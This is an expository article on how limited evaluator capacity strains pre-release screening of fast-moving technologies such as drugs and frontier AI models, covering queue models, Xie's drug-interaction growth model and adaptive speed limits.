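# Limited evaluation capacity and the screening of fast-moving technologies before release

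## What screening before release is, and what happens when evaluators are too few

Pre-deployment screening means examining products for danger before release so that dangerous ones can be stopped or changed. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screens new drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency screens new pesticides, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission screens new nuclear power plants. AI companies also test frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, before releasing them. Most risk management of this kind is still voluntary, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

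Screening takes people, time and equipment, which are all limited. A fast-moving technology strains these resources because more products arrive and each new one may take more work to understand. Evaluators may not be able to hire and train staff fast enough to keep up.

### Screening, standards, liability and recall

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, distinguishes screening from standard setting, another way to control dangerous products. Under screening, a company must show an agency that its product is acceptable before releasing it. Under standard setting, the company can proceed until an agency issues a rule, and the agency must show that the hazard is real. American regulators set standards for cars but screen aircraft.

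Under screening, the applicant pays for the tests and loses money for every month of delay, because the agency can refuse a product simply for lack of information. Huber imagines a pesticide that would earn its maker $19 million but needs $20 million of tests, so the maker never submits it, however safe it is. He uses the example to criticize screening, which he thinks keeps older and sometimes worse products in use. Even if one rejects his criticism, the distinction between screening and standard-setting matters when agencies are overloaded, because products stay on the market when a standard-setting agency falls behind but usually stay off it when a screening agency does.

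Laws differ in how strictly they keep products off the market before review. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI along the lines of aircraft certification, defines the strict form, approval regulation, as a regime in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has reviewed experiments on it and approved it. Other regimes give the regulator a deadline. The American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962. If a firm may sell its product once the deadline passes without a decision, an overloaded agency ends up letting products through unexamined.

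Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it happens. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the whole harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. These favour liability when a firm knows its product far better than any official does, and regulation when the firm could cause more damage than it could pay for. Many new technologies meet both conditions, which may be why Shavell's formal treatment, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), generally favours using the two together.

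Recall also comes after release, and it depends on getting the product back. In 1937 an American company shipped 633 crates of a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poison. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect what was left, and that more than 100 people died. A missed hazard can therefore also occupy the staff needed to evaluate the next product. Recall is barely possible for some products, such as AI models that users have already downloaded, because no agency can collect every copy.

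### The two errors

A screener can err by passing a dangerous product (a missed hazard) or by blocking or delaying a safe one. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, use the statistical terms Type I and Type II errors for these and give an example of each from drug regulation. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths over about five years to the drug in a memorandum. As an example of harm from delay, one critic estimated that the late arrival of the heart drug alprenolol, a beta-blocker, had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year.

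Carpenter and Ting add that the beta-blocker estimate lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no replication. That weakness is hard to avoid, since investigators can look for people hurt by a bad drug, but patients who die because a drug was delayed seldom know they were waiting for it. Regulators therefore tend to hear more about missed hazards than about delay, whichever does more harm.

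A stricter threshold lets through fewer bad products but rejects more good ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but evaluators need time to produce it. The main point of Carpenter and Ting's model is that firms decide what to submit by anticipating what the regulator will do. In the model, a regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products, but it can rarely identify those that fall just short of its standard. The applications a regulator receives therefore depend partly on how firms expect it to review them. If firms learn that reviews have become cursory, they have less reason to hold back their weaker products.

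### Load, capacity, coverage and intensity

Screening load is the testing and review that arriving products require in a period. It equals the number of products, *V*, times the work each one needs, *L*. Twenty products that each need ten reviewer-weeks make a load of 200 reviewer-weeks. Evaluation capacity, *C*, is how much competent testing and review the evaluator can do in the same period. Staff, time, tools, money and access all limit it. An outside evaluator of an AI model has only a limited time with the model before its release, called the access window. If that window is a few days long, extra staff may not help much.

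Coverage is the share of arriving products that evaluators examine. Screening intensity is the effort they spend on each product they examine, and it determines their chance of finding a danger if there is one. Intensity can vary between products. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes an approach in which evaluators start with low-effort tests and move to more demanding ones, with more realistic tasks and longer run-times, when the early results are inconclusive or point to higher risk. This saves effort on clearly harmless products, provided that the early tests can identify them.

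Evaluators can give every product its full review only while

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) starts from this inequality. The two factors on the left count equally, so a regulator that sees five products every year, with the work per product doubling annually, is in as much trouble as one that sees simple products whose number doubles annually.

### What gives when load exceeds capacity

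When load exceeds capacity, at least one of four things must happen. The queue may grow, so that every product gets a full review but waits longer and longer for it. Evaluators may examine fewer products and allow the rest to be released untested. They may examine every product, but less thoroughly. Or they may admit fewer products to review, by quota, fee or lottery, keeping the rest off the market and out of the queue.

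Longer queues and restricted admission hold back safe products, while lower coverage and less intensive reviews let dangerous ones out. An overloaded evaluator therefore chooses between these two errors, often without saying so. Less intensive review is the hardest of the four to see from outside, because an approval based on two weeks of work looks much like one based on ten. Naito argues that overloaded institutions ration access to review in any case, and can choose only whether to do so openly, under stated rules, or through delay and declining scrutiny.

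*Flow-by-Flow*, by Naito, a researcher in Japan, concerns patent applications, court filings and scientific papers rather than dangerous products. Generative AI lets people submit more of these than reviewers can properly read. The paper's queue result also applies to screening products before release, because it requires only that work arrives and that the hours available are limited. Let *K* be the hours available in each period, *A* the work that evaluators admit in the period, and *Q* the work still waiting from before. The backlog at the start of the next period is then *Q* + *A* − *K*, or zero if that number is negative.

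1. Review time never exceeds *K*, whatever arrives, because unfinished work carries over. This protects the depth of each review but puts no limit on the wait.
2. The backlog stays bounded only if the admitted load does. If admitted work never exceeds capacity by more than some amount *B* over any run of consecutive periods, the backlog never exceeds its starting level plus *B*. If admitted work exceeds capacity on average in the long run, the backlog grows without limit. So does the wait, which by a standard result of queueing theory, Little's law, equals the backlog divided by the rate at which evaluators complete work.
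3. If demand for review grows at a compound rate *g* while capacity stays fixed, a bounded backlog requires the admitted share of that demand to fall towards zero at rate *g*. With demand doubling every year, the share halves every year.

If evaluation capacity is fixed and demand keeps compounding, a regulator can delay but not avoid choosing between letting the backlog grow without limit and turning away a growing share of submissions.

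Capacity is rarely completely fixed, so suppose it grows. In the first year, an evaluator receives 20 products and can fully review all of them. The number of products then doubles each year, while capacity grows by 20% a year, which would be fast for a public agency.

| Year | Products arriving | Full reviews possible | Coverage if the rest go unexamined | Backlog if every product waits its turn |
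|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 16 |
| 2 | 80 | about 29 | 36% | about 67 |
| 3 | 160 | about 35 | about 22% | about 193 |

In the third year, the evaluator can fully review about 35 of 160 products. If it fully reviews every product, the backlog reaches more than five years of work at that year's pace. If it spreads its staff evenly across all the products, each review gets a little over two weeks instead of the earlier ten. If it accepts only the products it can fully review, it turns away about 125 that year alone.

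Suppose, for illustration, that one product in twenty is dangerous and that a full review catches four out of five dangerous products. At the start, one dangerous product arrives each year, and about one every five years gets through. By the third year eight arrive, and if the evaluator picks its 35 reviews at random and releases the rest, between six and seven get through. The number getting through each year has grown about thirty-threefold, although the number arriving has grown only eightfold. The evaluator also catches more dangerous products than before, roughly 1.4 a year instead of 0.8, so its record would seem to show an improvement. An evaluator that could guess which products were riskiest would do better, by an amount that depends on how well it guesses.

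Doubling the staff at the outset would delay the first shortfall by only about 16 months, according to Naito's formula for the case where load and capacity both compound. A one-time increase raises the starting capacity, but load still grows faster and eventually exceeds it. For lasting relief, capacity must grow faster or the work admitted must grow more slowly, until the two rates match. Naito calls the capacity inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and the numbers here are likewise an example, not a forecast.

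### The pacing problem and four responses

Legal scholars call the wider mismatch the "pacing problem". Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe it as the lag between innovation in industry and governance by politics and bureaucracies, citing a 2011 work by Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. Marchant told ASU News that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018).

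The phrase mostly concerns rulemaking. A shortage of evaluators is a narrower problem, and it can persist after a legislature has passed a good law. Both problems arise partly because public institutions take a long time to build. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers all take years, and they conclude that governments should start before the need is obvious. Bengio and colleagues call the corresponding problem in AI policy an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

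People who accept all of this still fall into roughly four camps about the remedy. One holds that governments should expand screening faster than the technology advances, because a quicker pace may require a more than proportionate increase in effort. Another would slow the technology to the speed at which people can learn about it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives this view a formal basis with a speed limit, a cap on how much a technology may scale up per unit of time.

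A third camp prefers staged release, in which a product goes to a few users first and wider release depends on what they and the developer learn. The last camp would have developers, private auditors or machines do the testing instead of the government. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and that companies be required to buy those regulators' services. Clark works at Anthropic, a developer of frontier models, so the proposal comes partly from the industry it would regulate.

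Much of the disagreement is over questions of fact. Expanding evaluation capacity is enough only if it can grow about as fast as the workload. People who doubt that it can have a reason to slow the technology instead, though the harm from delay depends on how much good the products would have done. Staged release makes sense when dangers show up in use and the early harm is small enough to reverse, but much less sense for a product that could do irreparable damage in its first week. Handing the tests to others depends on whether testers paid by the developer will report bad news, and on whether anyone with the power to stop a release still has the time and skill to check their reports.

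## The view that screening must grow faster than the technology

If each product takes as much work to evaluate as before, twice as many products require twice as many reviewers. But in the capacity inequality *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, the work per product, *L*, may rise when products arrive faster. A society that will accept only a certain number of missed hazards a year must examine each product more thoroughly as the number of products grows. Evaluators may also have to check each new product against all those already in use, and there are more of these every year. If either is true, evaluation capacity has to grow faster than the technology, and a government that keeps its staff in proportion to the number of applications will fall behind.

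### A fixed tolerance for missed hazards

The following derivation uses invented numbers and is only an illustration. Let *n* products arrive each year, of which a share *p* are dangerous. Evaluators spend effort *e* on each product and find a danger that is there with probability 1 − exp(−*ae*), where *a* measures how much a unit of effort achieves. Every extra unit of effort then catches the same fraction of the dangers that remain. On average,

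missed hazards per year = *np* × exp(−*ae*).

If society tolerates *H* missed hazards a year, the effort each product needs is

*e* = ln(*np*/*H*) / *a*,

and total effort is *n* times that. A faster pace therefore raises both the number of reviews and the length of each one.

Suppose that 10 products arrive a year, 5% of them are dangerous, and society tolerates one missed hazard every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. The total screening effort required is then 23/*a*. With 20 products a year it is 60/*a*, so doubling the number of products multiplies the effort by 2.6.

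| Products per year | Effort per product | Total effort needed | Missed hazards per year if total effort stays at 23/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3/*a* | 23/*a* | 0.05 |
| 20 | 3.0/*a* | 60/*a* | 0.32 |
| 40 | 3.7/*a* | 148/*a* | 1.1 |
| 80 | 4.4/*a* | 351/*a* | 3.0 |

If the evaluator's staff does not grow, doubling the number of products raises the rate of missed hazards from one every 20 years to about one every three years. At 80 products a year, three of the four dangerous ones pass screening.

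The screening work needs to grow only modestly faster than the number of products, because the excess comes from a logarithm, and the excess shrinks as the numbers rise. Going from 40 to 80 products multiplies the work by 2.4. A stricter tolerance also brings the factor closer to 2. If society tolerates only a hundredth as many missed hazards, going from 10 to 20 products multiplies the work by 2.2. But if screening doesn't expand, missed hazards rise about 63-fold under this stricter tolerance, compared with sixfold under the original one.

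The result also requires that society limit missed hazards per year, not per product. If it tolerates one missed hazard in every 200 products, the effort per product stays the same and total effort grows only in proportion to the number of products. The same happens if evaluators weigh the cost of each extra hour of testing against the harm it prevents, provided that every missed hazard does equal damage, because an hour spent on one drug prevents the same expected harm whether or not another drug arrives that year. Weighing cost against harm seems more sensible for ordinary products, since twice as many useful drugs may justify twice as many mistakes. A yearly limit makes more sense for disasters that a society could survive only rarely, since it cannot withstand more of them just because more products arrive.

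The formula for finding dangers matters even more. Suppose the chance of missing a danger is 1/(1 + *ae*), so that each further hour of testing finds a smaller fraction of the remaining dangers. Ten products a year then need a total effort of 90/*a*, and 20 products need 380/*a*, more than four times as much. If instead no available test can find 5% of the dangers, then at 20 products a year those dangers alone use up the whole tolerance of 0.05, and no finite number of staff would be enough without better tests. If tests fall behind what products can do, *a* shrinks, and the effort needed grows even if the number of products a year stays the same.

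### Products that interact with one another

Products that are safe alone can be dangerous in combination. Opioid painkillers and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are both useful medicines, but the FDA noticed that emergency visits and overdose deaths from taking them together tripled between 2004 and 2011. Danxia Xie's working paper *Regulatory Growth Theory* (2017) uses this example and builds such interactions into a model of economic growth. Xie, an economist at Tsinghua University, argues that they explain why both regulation and research have become so expensive.

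The regulator in the model resembles the FDA. At any time, *M* approved products are in use and inventors produce Δ*E* new candidates. A firm must test the benefit of its candidate and also whether the candidate interacts badly with each of the *M* existing products, which makes 1 + *M* results. The regulator checks every result, and each check takes *ω* units of labour. The staff it needs, *z*, is therefore

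*z* = *ω*(1 + *M*)Δ*E*.

Suppose 1,000 products are in use, 50 candidates arrive each year, and checking one result takes one working day. With 1,001 results to check for each candidate, the regulator has 1,001 × 50 = 50,050 days of work a year, enough for about 200 reviewers who each work 250 days. If both the stock of products and the yearly number of candidates double, the work grows to 2,001 × 100 = 200,100 days, and the regulator needs about 800 reviewers, four times as many.

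The stock takes time to double, though. Suppose the regulator at first approves 20 of 50 candidates each year, then doubles its pace to 40 of 100. It needs 400 reviewers immediately, but the stock takes 25 years to reach 2,000, when the regulator needs 800. At the old pace, the stock would have reached 1,500 by then and the regulator would have needed 300 reviewers, so the faster pace has multiplied the work by about 2.7. The increase approaches a factor of four only in the very long run, when the products that were there at the start make up a small share of the stock.

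The regulator approves a candidate only if its benefit exceeds the number of bad interactions it would add, each counted as one unit of harm. Xie gives every candidate the same benefit, *b*, and every pair of products the same probability, *q*, of interacting. The number of interactions then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *M* tosses of a biased coin, where *M* is the number of products in use. The share of candidates approved is the probability that the number of interactions is below *b*, and it falls as *M* grows. With Xie's estimate of 3.5% for *q* and, for illustration, a benefit worth 50 interactions, the regulator approves about 99% of candidates when 1,000 products are in use, about a third at 1,500, and fewer than 1% at 2,000.

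Firms have to recover the cost of their failures from the candidates that succeed. The expected cost of an approved innovation is therefore the cost of inventing, testing and reviewing one candidate, divided by the share approved. As the number of products grows, testing and review become more expensive and the share approved falls sharply. Xie proves that the expected cost eventually rises faster than exponentially with the number of products. In standard growth models of the kind economist Paul Romer introduced, this cost stays constant because accumulated knowledge raises research productivity as fast as wages rise.

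The profit from an approved innovation has an upper limit that depends on the size of the labour force. Once there are enough products, the expected cost exceeds that limit and firms stop inventing. A larger labour force only delays this. Xie finds that innovation also stops under a planner who allocates labour in the public interest, so markets are not the only cause. Until then, with a conventional value for capital's share of income, consumers in the model gain from additional products even though the number of harmful interactions grows with the square of the number of products.

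The model also gives two reasons for public spending on evaluation. Each approved product adds a test that every later candidate must pass, but the firm that sells the product does not pay for those tests. Knowledge about dangerous combinations is a public good, since anyone can use it once somebody has found it, so private firms have too little reason to look for it.

The regulator in Xie's model never has a backlog. It charges firms for whatever staff it needs, somewhat as the FDA has charged application fees since 1992, and hires that staff from the same labour force that supplies researchers and factory workers. A rising load therefore makes innovation more expensive instead of causing long queues or careless reviews. An agency with a fixed budget would face the same rising load but couldn't hire more staff to handle it.

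### The evidence from drugs

Xie tested the idea of growing interactions on DrugBank, a database of drugs and their known interactions. Over five decades, the number of approved drugs rose 3.4-fold and the number of interaction types 12-fold. The square of 3.4 is 11.6, so this is close to what a squared relationship would give. Xie's fitted curve is

interactions = 0.0172 × drugs² + 0.7618 × drugs − 1,236.8,

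and it fits much better than a straight line. It cannot describe the early years, since it gives a negative number of interactions for fewer than about 247 drugs.

Xie then searched the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System, which had received up to 7 million reports since 2004, for patients taking pairs of drugs that DrugBank listed as interacting. About a third of the nearly 50,000 listed pairs appeared in the reports. Doctors evidently prescribe many of these combinations, although a report that names both drugs does not prove that their interaction caused the harm. Xie also cites a 2004 study that found serious drug interactions had contributed to half of the recent drug withdrawals from the American market. Interactions are therefore a source of missed hazards, whatever their exact number.

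The squared curve follows mostly from the number of possible pairs. *N* drugs form about *N*²/2 pairs, so if 3.5% of all pairs interact, there are about 0.0175 × *N*² interactions, almost exactly the main term in Xie's equation. The substantive finding is that newer drugs were about as likely as older ones to interact with the rest. The argument therefore depends on whether the 3.5% rate reflects the drugs themselves or only how thoroughly researchers had looked for interactions.

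Later versions of DrugBank suggest that the growth in recorded drug interactions mostly reflects more searching. Udrescu, Ardelean and Udrescu (2023), in *The curse and blessing of abundance*, traced the database's records from January 2011 to January 2022. The number of drugs with at least one recorded interaction rose from 1,198 to 4,417, and the number of interactions from 12,089 to 1,252,028. If the share of possible pairs recorded as interacting had stayed constant, the number of interactions would have grown about 14-fold. It grew more than 100-fold because the share rose from about 2% to 13%. The FDA approves only a few dozen new drugs a year, so most of the increase must have come from adding information about existing drugs.

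This makes the model's numbers unreliable, though it does not by itself explain Xie's curve, because Xie used a single version of the database and assigned each interaction to the year in which the FDA approved the newer drug. In the model, a benefit worth 50 interactions equals the expected harm at about 1,400 products if 3.5% of pairs interact, but at only about 400 if 13% do. Nobody can predict from such data when innovation would stop. The true share could be even higher because, as Udrescu and colleagues stress, an interaction missing from the database may be one that nobody has found yet.

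Other trends that Xie cites fit the theory but have other possible causes. The expected research cost of an approved drug, adjusted for inflation, rose from $20 million in 1950 to almost $2.5 billion in 2010, while American GDP rose only fivefold. Clinical trials' share of pharmaceutical research spending rose from less than 40% in the 1970s to more than 70% in the 2000s. But these trials also test whether a drug works, and Xie does not separate out the cost of looking for interactions. Xie also quotes industry figures for 2014, which show that about 5% of companies' research spending went to the approval stage and about 65% to clinical trials. Reviewers can therefore be in short supply while firms themselves pay a far larger bill for testing.

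The ratio of approved drugs to drug patents fell from around 10% in the 1950s to 0.2% in the 2010s. Xie presents this as the falling approval share in the model. But the FDA approved around 30 new drugs a year throughout, so the ratio fell because firms took out more patents, and the fall is little evidence of how the FDA treated applications. Xie also notes that firms generally submit a drug only when they are almost sure of approval. The model matched the trend only after Xie let the regulator's tolerance for interactions rise slightly over time.

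### The evidence from regulators' budgets

Between 1960 and 2014, the budgets of American federal regulators rose almost 20-fold after inflation, while GDP rose fivefold. Xie sees this as a sign that regulation has to grow faster than the economy as risks multiply, and points out that spending on social and financial regulation grew while spending on traditional business regulation stayed fairly flat.

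Much of this money has nothing to do with reviewing products. The usual series for such figures also begins in 1960. According to *Regulators’ Budget*, from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, it includes Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). A large increase in 2003 came mainly from adding the TSA, which had nearly 60,000 employees, according to the Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Spending Soars*. The series classes homeland security as social regulation, so growth in that category does not show that new technologies required more review.

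Febrizio's *Regulators' Budget* (2020) shows how much the parts can differ. Federal regulators had an estimated 286,647 staff in 2020 and spent $77.8 billion. The president's budget for the following year proposed to cut spending on environmental and energy regulation by 13.1% after inflation, but to raise it by 3.1% for homeland security and by 2.6% for consumer safety and health, which includes the FDA. Budgets also depend on what politicians want to fund, so even a series limited to product reviewers would show only how much screening governments bought, which may have been too little or too much.

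### Whether evaluators must check every pair

Xie's staffing formula follows from a legal assumption that the regulator verifies every test result in every application. The regulator could instead check a random sample. If it checked 100 results per application, it would need 20 reviewers in the earlier example instead of 200. After the stock and the number of candidates had both doubled, it would need 40 instead of 800. Its work would grow only in proportion to the number of applications.

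A sample of this size would have a more than 99% chance of catching a firm that had faked 5% of its results. The chance of catching a firm that had hidden one dangerous interaction would be only about 10% among 1,000 results and about 5% among 2,000. Heavy penalties could partly make up for the low chance of detection. But sampling wouldn't reduce the firms' own testing, which would still grow with the stock, so innovation in Xie's model would still become more expensive and eventually stop.

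Risk tiers give riskier products or combinations more attention, and how much they help depends on how evaluators define them. If evaluators check each candidate against the riskiest tenth of existing products, they do a tenth of the work of checking against all of them. But when the numbers of candidates and existing products both double, the work still quadruples, from 20 reviewers to 80. If they check each candidate against a fixed list of 100 representative products, the work only doubles. A constant percentage saving delays the need for more reviewers, much as a one-time increase in staff does. To stop the work per product from rising, evaluators need a limit on the number of checks that does not grow with the stock.

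For drugs, such a limit is plausible because interactions come in groups. DrugBank lists 1,236 approved drugs that interact with the painkiller ibuprofen. One is the HIV drug abacavir, which may leave the body more slowly when taken with ibuprofen. A pharmacologist who knows how ibuprofen affects excretion can predict many such interactions without testing each pair. Xie's model treats every pair as a separate random event, so a result for one pair doesn't help predict another. That assumption may be more accurate for a new kind of product whose mechanisms nobody understands yet. Xie also recommends testing only the likeliest scenarios as interactions multiply, which amounts to abandoning the rule that produced the squared growth.

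Reducing the work per check would help too. If the work needed to check one result halves every time the stock doubles, the staff needed per application stays the same. It is unclear whether machines or private auditors can save that much work without missing more hazards. Toxicologists can also test many substances at once. Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, recommend tests on living cells that measure the combined effect of hundreds or thousands of chemicals, including unknown ones. They would test samples of water, soil and living things, so the chemicals would already be in the environment. This makes the method better suited to monitoring than to screening before release.

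Some of Xie's other simplifications understate the problem. The main model covers only pairs, but an appendix gives examples of harmful combinations of three and four drugs. Twenty products form 190 pairs but more than a million combinations of any size. A regulator could not test them all and would have to choose which to examine, so the amount of screening would depend more on that choice than on the number of combinations.

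The model also assumes that products never leave the market, so the stock can only grow. Suppose instead that regulators approve 30 products a year and each stays in use for 40 years. The stock then levels off at 1,200, and the work per application levels off too. If the yearly numbers of candidates and approvals both doubled, the stock would level off at 2,400 and the total work would quadruple, because there would be twice as many applications and each would take twice as much work. The claim that screening must grow more than in proportion to the pace of innovation therefore still holds, but the prediction that innovation must end may not.

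The approval rule is the weakest part of the model, and Xie concedes in a footnote that it may not be optimal. It counts mild and deadly interactions equally and ignores how many people would take both drugs. It also only lets the regulator approve or reject a drug. When the FDA learned about the interaction between opioids and benzodiazepines, it left both on the market and required its most prominent warning on their labels. A warning keeps most of the benefit of each drug and prevents some of the harm. Under Xie's rule, ibuprofen would need a benefit greater than 1,236 interactions to be approved today. The predicted collapse in approvals is therefore due in large part to the rule, but the growth in checking does not depend on it.

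### Other accounts of how much screening a given pace requires

Few formal models derive the necessary amount of screening from the pace of innovation. Economists more often hold the evaluator's ability to learn fixed and ask what should happen to the technology, as Koh and Sanguanmoo do with their speed limit. Environmental scientists have connected screening to the pace of innovation more directly, though without a staffing formula like Xie's.

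Jahnke and colleagues start from the planetary boundaries framework, which sets limits on human pressure on the Earth. One limit covers "novel entities", mainly synthetic chemicals and plastics. They recount that earlier researchers declared this limit crossed because chemicals were entering production and the environment faster than anyone could assess, monitor and manage them. By that standard, a technology is moving too fast whenever screening cannot keep up with it.

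Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary”*, objected that this describes a limit of society, not of the planet. A shortage of assessments shows that people do not know whether the chemicals are safe, not that the chemicals are dangerous. Kunnas nonetheless thought that humanity had probably crossed the planet's limit as well. The distinction affects how much screening would need to expand, because a backlog of mostly harmless products calls for much less extra work than the same number of dangerous ones.

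Researchers later quantified the argument about chemicals by setting the safe quantity of insufficiently studied novel entities at zero. Jahnke and colleagues reject this limit as unattainable, because societies depend on these substances and lack the capacity to assess them all. They propose tolerating some uncertainty and deciding which groups of chemicals, effects and regions to prioritize. Under the earlier derivation, a tolerance of zero requires infinite effort if any product might be dangerous.

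*Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) argues more broadly that institutions must develop solutions as quickly as innovation creates problems, which becomes difficult when innovation accelerates. It describes the result as a limit on how much innovation a society can assimilate. This argument supports screening that keeps up with the technology, but not necessarily screening that grows faster than it, because the argument does not specify how much work each new problem takes.

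The pace may also matter less than how many companies are developing the technology and how predictable its progress is. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators of frontier AI will need more resources if more companies reach the frontier or if progress becomes harder to predict. More companies would mean more products to test, and less predictable progress would make it harder to know which tests to prepare. A regulator could face either problem even if the best models improved no faster than before.

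Competition between firms can also make screening harder. In the model in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024), firms know more about their innovation than the regulator, which has to learn from them. When firms compete more, the regulator is less able to extract what they know, and they are less likely to persuade it to approve. If the technology is moving faster because more firms are competing, evaluators may therefore need to do more of their own testing for each product. The model covers the approval decision but not staffing, so it gives a reason for greater effort but no estimate of how much.

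Screening can also do more harm than good. *Gatekeeping, Selection, and Welfare* (Del Prato and Zacchia, 2026) models entrepreneurs who pay for a rough indication of how productive their business would be, then decide whether to pay to enter the market. More precise screening makes that indication more reliable but entry more expensive. The firms that enter are more productive on average, but fewer entrepreneurs try, and consumers have fewer products to choose from. Beyond some point, greater precision can leave people worse off. The model is about unproductive firms rather than products that injure people, so it leaves out the main benefit of safety screening. A government that expands screening still has to account for the useful products that never reach the market because testing costs too much, like the pesticide in Huber's example.

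## The view that the technology should be slowed to the speed of learning

Slowing a technology reduces the number of products arriving in each period and gives evaluators longer to study each one. It also makes people wait for useful products and can prolong their exposure to dangerous existing technology. The case for slowing therefore depends on how much people learn during the delay.

### A cap that moves with the regulator's knowledge

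Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, model a single firm that chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology in each period. They call this the technology's level. The firm can raise or keep the level, but never lower it. The technology is either good or bad, and at first nobody knows which. Society gains nothing at level zero. Above that, a higher level brings larger gains if the technology is good and larger losses if it is bad.

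The firm and the regulator learn in two ways. Raising the level gives them experience with the technology but risks locking in something dangerous. Waiting also brings information, but it postpones the benefits. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other, because some side effects may appear only after people have used a technology widely and for a long time.

The firm gains more than society from a good technology or suffers less from a bad one. If society's payoff in a period is *v*, the firm's is *g*(*v*), where *g* is an increasing convex function with *g*(0) = 0. For example, the firm might collect the whole gain but bear only half of any loss. The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator doesn't know what else the firm knows or how far its incentives differ from society's, so it looks for a rule that works whatever the firm knows and whatever its incentives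 are.

The regulator may use any schedule of taxes on the firm's path. A speed limit is the schedule that charges nothing up to a cap and an infinite amount above it. To set the cap, the regulator works out what it would do if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. It chooses levels *ℓ*₁ ≤ *ℓ*₂ ≤ … to maximize

E[ Σ *β*^(*t*−1) × *v*(*θ*, *ℓ*ₜ) ],

where *θ* is the technology's true type, good or bad, and *β*, a number below 1, discounts later periods. These levels become the cap. Because they change with the regulator's information, Koh and Sanguanmoo call the speed limit adaptive.

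Let *W*(*φ*, *F*, *U*) be society's expected payoff when the regulator uses rule *φ* and the firm learns by process *F* and has preferences *U*. The first theorem is that the speed limit, *φ*\*, maximizes

min over *F* and *U* of *W*(*φ*, *F*, *U*).

No other rule guarantees society more in the worst case than the cap does. The firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can beat the regulator's own best plan. Society never does worse under the cap than it would under that plan, because a firm stays below the cap only when it sees enough danger in going further. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, society would want it to hold back too.

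The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator has no alternative that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. In symbols, after any history *h* there is no *φ*′ with *W*ₕ(*φ*′, *F*, *U*) ≥ *W*ₕ(*φ*, *F*, *U*) for all *F* and *U* and a strict inequality for some. If the technology has finitely many levels, *φ*\* is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best guarantee over both the firm's learning and its preferences. A regulator could match the guarantee with a rule that also rewards the firm for approaching the cap, but it would later want to drop the reward, because a firm that sees danger stops sooner without one.

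A small example shows how the cap works. There are two periods and two levels, 0 and 1. At level 1, society gains 1 in each period if the technology is good and loses 1 if it is bad. A gain in the second period counts 0.9 times as much as one in the first. The technology has a 60% chance of being good, and the regulator learns whether it is good at the start of the second period.

Going to level 1 immediately has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per period, or 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38 in total. Waiting, then going to level 1 only if the technology is good, has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The regulator therefore sets the cap at 0 in the first period and raises it to 1 in the second if the news is good. A firm that bears only half of the losses expects 0.76 from going immediately and 0.54 from waiting, so it would wait only if the regulator required it to.

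### Whether a regulator that knows less should set a lower cap

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has no variable for staff or budgets, so evaluation capacity matters only through what the regulator knows and when. The same example shows that having fewer evaluators can lead a regulator to set either a lower or a higher cap.

| Chance that the technology is good | Regulator learns the truth in period 2 | Regulator learns nothing |
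|---|---|---|
| 60% | Cap of 0 at first, then 1 if good (worth 0.54) | Cap of 1 at once (worth 0.38) |
| 40% | Cap of 0 at first, then 1 if good (worth 0.36) | Cap of 0 for good (worth 0) |

A regulator that will learn nothing has no reason to wait. It allows the technology immediately if it is optimistic and blocks it permanently if it is pessimistic. Extra information never makes the regulator worse off, since the regulator can ignore it. Here the information is worth 0.16 in the optimistic case and 0.36 in the pessimistic one, and society should pay no more than that for the evaluators who supply it.

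The tests must also be accurate enough to justify waiting. Suppose the regulator, instead of learning the truth, gets a test result in the second period that is right with probability *q*. With a 60% chance that the technology is good, waiting for an informative test is worth 0.9 × (*q* − 0.4). This exceeds 0.38 only if *q* is above about 82%. If the test is less accurate, the regulator should let the firm go ahead at once.

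An agency therefore has a good reason to impose a delay if its tests will soon give reliable answers, but may not if it is merely short of staff. If an understaffed agency thinks the technology is probably bad, under the model it should block the technology until evidence arrives. Because that evidence may never arrive, this policy is hard to describe as slowing the technology down.

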